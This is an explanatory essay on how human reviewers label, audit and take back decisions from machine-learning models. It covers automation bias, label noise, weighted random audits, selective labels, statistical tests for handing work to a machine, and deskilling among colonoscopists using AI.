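Showing reviewers the model's confidence may also make them miss some of its mistakes. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested a display of the model's uncertainty with people correcting the boxes it had drawn around objects in images. People who saw the display edited the low-uncertainty boxes less often than people who didn't. This saves effort if the model's confidence is accurate, but otherwise confident mistakes enter the training data with a reviewer's approval.

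Repeated retraining could make reviewers more likely to copy a model's suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), people stayed critical of a fixed model's suggestions and corrected many of them. The paper warns that they may be less critical of a model that keeps learning from their own labels, but its results were mixed, since one person accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted.

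### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Careful reviewers who never see the machine's answer still make mistakes, and their mistakes limit how accurate a model can appear. If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect model will seem to be wrong 5% of the time. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that random label errors raise a model's measured error even when its real performance is unchanged.

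The rate at which two reviewers agree gives a rough estimate of how often each is right. Suppose they answer a yes-or-no question, are each right with probability *p*, and make unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement *a* is

$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If two reviewers agree on 82% of cases with two possible answers, each is right about 90% of the time, and a perfect model would also match either of them only 90% of the time. When there are hundreds of possible answers, two people who are both wrong rarely choose the same wrong one, so their agreement rate is close to the square of each person's accuracy. The injury-coding experts who agreed on 70.4% of codes would then each be right about 84% of the time, provided every report had one right code. These estimates are too high if reviewers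 share misunderstandings, because they then agree on wrong answers.

For training, an organization usually does better to label more cases once than to label fewer cases several times. As a rule of thumb from learning theory, yes-or-no labels with a random error rate *e* are worth about (1 − 2*e*)² as much as perfect ones. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, 3,000 cases labeled once are worth about 1,920 perfect labels. Using the same 3,000 labels to take a majority vote of three on each of 1,000 cases raises accuracy to 97.2%, but the 1,000 resulting labels are worth only about 890 perfect ones.

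Extra labels are more useful in a test set than in a training set, because label errors limit what the test can measure. The method that needs the fewest labels is to get two for each case and a third only when they differ. In this example the first two differ on 18% of cases, so it takes an average of 2.18 labels per case instead of three to reach the same 97.2% accuracy.

Removing doubtful labels can also help. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to filter the support agents' labels, removing 14% of the examples before training the search models. Without the filter, the share of relevant documents found fell from 0.708 to 0.670, so labels from live conversations did no better on this measure than labels from the company's older process. A filter like this could also discard correct labels that the model rates as implausible, so an organization should have people check a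 sample of what it removes.

### Dividing the labelling between people and models

Language models can also label cases, at a much lower cost than people. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people evaluate AI suggestions, cites a method called CoAnnotating that divides labeling between people and a model according to the model's uncertainty. Deferral divides decisions in the same way.

Suppose a company has 10,000 items to label. A person charges a dollar per item and a model costs one cent.

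| | Person's errors | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 items on which the model is confident | 230 | 140 |
| 3,000 items on which it is uncertain | 270 | 660 |
| All 10,000 items | 500 | 800 |

Having the model label everything and a person relabel the uncertain items costs 3,100 dollars and leaves 410 errors. Having a person label everything costs 10,000 dollars and leaves 500 errors. But the model's 140 errors on the items it was confident about may all be of one kind, while the person's 230 errors on those items may be scattered, and a new model would learn errors of one kind more easily. The total number of errors is therefore not enough to choose between the two methods.

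In *Project Kaleidoscope*, a language model proposes labels, people label a review set, and only models that match the people's labels closely enough contribute to the automated score. But the people see the proposed labels while they work, so a model could pass partly because they copied the suggestions. Having people label some of the review set without suggestions would show how much this affects which models pass.

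### Audit samples and weighting

A random audit covers the confident decisions that would otherwise go unreviewed. Reviewers should see neither the machine's answer nor the reason for selecting the case. In Texas, people similarly score a random tenth of exam answers without seeing the scoring engine's marks.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) explains how to correct for uneven selection. It tested models that predict laboratory test results so that doctors can avoid wasteful tests. If doctors skip a test on a model's advice, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The paper proposes adding some randomness to the alerts, so that some of these tests still happen, and weighting the results by how likely each was to be available. In simulations, this recovered the models' true performance.

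The weight is one divided by the case's chance of review, π:

$$\text{estimated errors}=\sum_{\text{reviewed errors } i}\frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose careful reviewers label all 5,000 deferred cases and a random 1% of the 95,000 automatic ones. They find 1,800 errors among the deferred cases and 12 among the 950 audited cases. Each audited error counts as 100 because only 1 in 100 automatic cases was audited, so the estimated total is 1,800 plus 1,200, or 3% of all decisions. Without this weighting, 1,812 errors in 5,950 reviewed cases would suggest an error rate of 30%. The estimate is rough, because 12 audited errors are consistent with about 600 to 2,100 errors among the automatic decisions.

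Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, set out the assumptions behind this kind of correction. Every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label, and that chance must depend only on recorded information. A confidence threshold breaks the first condition unless there is also a random audit, but it meets the second because the machine uses only recorded information. The second condition can fail when a judge or doctor makes the decision, because they may notice things that nobody records. For that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results.

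Ulichney and Coston also correct for differences between the patients in the data and those at a new hospital. On intensive-care records, correcting for both problems gave a better estimate of a model's real error than correcting for either one alone. An organization that uses one site's threshold at another may have to make both corrections.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right, as when a borrower repays a loan or a cancer appears between screenings. These outcomes don't depend on a reviewer's attention, but they can take years, and the decision may affect them.

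In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed what happens when people act on a model's predictions and engineers then retrain it on the results. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of an emergency for each of 100 patients, and doctors respond with treatment that cuts the risk to 10%. A new model trained on these patients will predict a 10% risk for similar patients. If it replaces the old model and doctors stop the treatment, about 40 in every 100 such patients will have an emergency. The training data therefore need to record the treatment as well as the outcome.

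In other cases, the decision prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect never to recover, and nobody can then know whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tests models separately on these patients, using experts' judgements of what would have happened. The judgements are imperfect, but leaving these patients out would mean testing the models only on cases where the outcome is certain.

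### A separate queue for useful labels

Most of the cases labelled in a random audit are ones the machine gets right. In their model of content moderation, Lykouris and Weng add a queue for the posts whose labels would most improve later decisions. They show why it is needed with the example of a platform that has text posts and videos. Half the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the software has no labels for videos. Text posts keep getting views for 96 times as long as videos, so reviewing a text post always prevents more harm today than reviewing a video.

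A rule that considers only the current post therefore has reviewers spend their time on text posts. Lykouris and Weng prove that the probability of the platform reviewing no videos over *T* periods is at least 1 − 2/*T*. Without labels for videos, the software leaves every video up, although 19 in 20 are harmful.

Their remedy is a second queue that holds at most one post, which reviewers take before anything else. For each kind of post, the software calculates a range for the average harm. If the range extends clearly on both sides of zero, the software can't determine whether to keep or remove such posts by default, and the next one enters the second queue if it is empty. After about 8,000 periods, at most about 90 labels would be enough, by their formula, to establish that videos are harmful on average. Reviewers could then return to the text posts, and the software would remove new videos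 by default.

This avoids a weakness of uncertainty sampling, which keeps selecting inherently ambiguous cases such as the job title "firefighter/paramedic". Each label narrows the range for the average of a kind of case, even if individual cases remain unpredictable, so cases of that kind eventually stop being queued for review. But the method works with kinds of case that somebody has already defined. If fake photographs are a small part of a category called "refund claims with photographs", the average for that category may look fine, and finding the fakes still requires a random audit or a deliberate search.

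The value of extra labels also changes over time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies decisions such as lending, in which accepting a case reveals its outcome. In the simplest version of the problem, the best policy is to accept cases more readily at first, partly to learn from them, and to become stricter as labels accumulate. Similarly, a review team could audit a large share of a new model's decisions and then reduce that share, as long as it increases the share again when conditions change.

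### A statistical test for handover

An organization needs about 3,000 random cases with no errors to show with 95% confidence that a machine's error rate is below 0.1%, as in the silent comparison of refund claims. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. A test that finds no errors therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate. If the machine makes a few mistakes, the test has to be larger to show the same bound.

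| Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |

The organization has to set the number of cases in advance. If it keeps starting new tests until the machine passes one, even a machine that makes too many errors will eventually pass.

The test also assumes that the labels are right. If 2% of them are wrong, a perfect machine will disagree with about 60 of the 3,000 and fail. Even if the organization subtracted the expected 2%, it would need roughly 130,000 cases to distinguish a perfect machine from one that errs 0.1% of the time, and it would have to know the labels' error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

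Copied labels, by contrast, hide the machine's errors. Suppose the machine gets 1% of cases wrong and reviewers who see its answers catch 13.6% of those errors. In 3,000 cases, the machine will make about 30 errors, but the log will show only about four disagreements. A log with no disagreements is suspicious if the reviewers normally make mistakes 2% of the time, because they were probably copying the machine.

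A better procedure is to collect blind labels and send each disagreement with the machine to experts who don't know which answer is the machine's. If the machine errs 0.1% of the time and the labels are 2% wrong, about 63 of the 3,000 cases will go to the experts, who should find that the machine was wrong in about three. That result would not prove that the machine's error rate is below 0.1%, but it would separate the machine's mistakes from the reviewers'. If the experts can't agree either, an error rate of 0.1% has no clear meaning for those cases, and the organization can only check whether the machine agrees with people as often as people agree with one another.

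Some tests remain inconclusive however many cases they include. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes testing a machine on loans that human officers had already decided. If the machine would refuse a loan that an officer approved, the repayment record shows which decision was right, but refused loans have no repayment record, so the test can't show whether the machine would have been right to approve them.

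Suppose the machine would approve 720 applicants, of whom officers approved 650 and refused 70. If 26 of the 650 defaulted, the default rate among the machine's approvals could be anywhere from 3.6%, if all 70 refused applicants would have repaid, to 13.3%, if none would have. More applications of the same mix would not narrow this range. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing the machine with the most lenient human decision-maker, whose cases have the most known outcomes. D'Amour explains that Ben-Michael and colleagues have since narrowed the range by combining cases from two groups of decision-makers in a randomized trial. The lender could estimate the default rate directly by approving some of the disputed loans at random, but it would lose money on those that defaulted.

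### Fewer labels and harder cases after a handover

After a handover, an organization has fewer labels to help it detect a change in conditions. Suppose the model's error rate on the 900 refund claims it now decides each day rises from 2% to 4%. When reviewers labelled every claim, this rise would have shown up within days. An audit of 20 claims a day would need about 400 claims, or four working weeks, to detect it reliably. By then, the model would have made about 360 extra errors.

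The cases left for people are also harder. In a queue of 3,000 routine cases and 2,000 difficult ones, reviewers might spend two minutes on each routine case and get 2% of them wrong, but spend six minutes on each difficult case and get 10% wrong. Automating the routine cases removes 60% of the queue but only a third of the reviewing time. The reviewers' error rate rises from 5.2% to 10%, even though they are as careful as before. Their labels are therefore less reliable for training, and the cases they label are the ones the model most needs to learn.

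Further improvement also becomes slower. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares fixing a system's failures to collecting a full set of coupons, where the last few take longest to find. Suppose a model handles 1,000 situations wrongly, one of the 1,000 arises at random in each round, and engineers fix each failure they see. Fixing them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average, and the last ten account for about 2,900 of those.

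Chang and colleagues recommend fixing whole groups of related failures. They describe a driverless car that hit a parked fire engine in 2023, and another car with the same system that was involved in a potentially fatal crash with a parked school bus two years later. The first fix may have covered fire engines but not stopped public-service vehicles in general. If the 1,000 situations fall into 100 equal groups and each fix covers a whole group, the job takes about 520 rounds, or about 1,040 if half the attempted fixes fail. The advantage disappears if the remaining failures have little in common, which an organization can learn only by examining them.

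### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Returning work to people is a safeguard only if they can still do it. The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

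The study covered only three months before and three months after the centres introduced AI, and it did not assign patients at random. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often the doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

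| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for patient differences, the inexperienced doctors' results were almost the same at the end as at the start. The change among experienced doctors was not statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do.

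The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people work without AI again. Reviewers after a handover are more like the Polish doctors, because the machine remains in use and people take over only occasionally.

People may also learn from a machine. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, though the study included only six doctors and relied on past records. In all three studies, doctors kept examining patients themselves. A handover takes routine cases away altogether, which could cause a greater loss of skill, but none of these studies tested that.

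Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, recommend periodic assessments in which trainees reach a diagnosis without AI. They compare this to aviation, where regulators expect pilots to keep practising manual flying. Their editorial offers no data on whether such assessments preserve skill, but a review team could try the idea with little extra work, because reviewers who label audit cases without seeing the machine's answer are also practising. An audit of 20 refund claims a day would give 30 reviewers less than one claim each, but it would give a rotating group of four people five each, and their accuracy would show whether they could take the work back from the machine.
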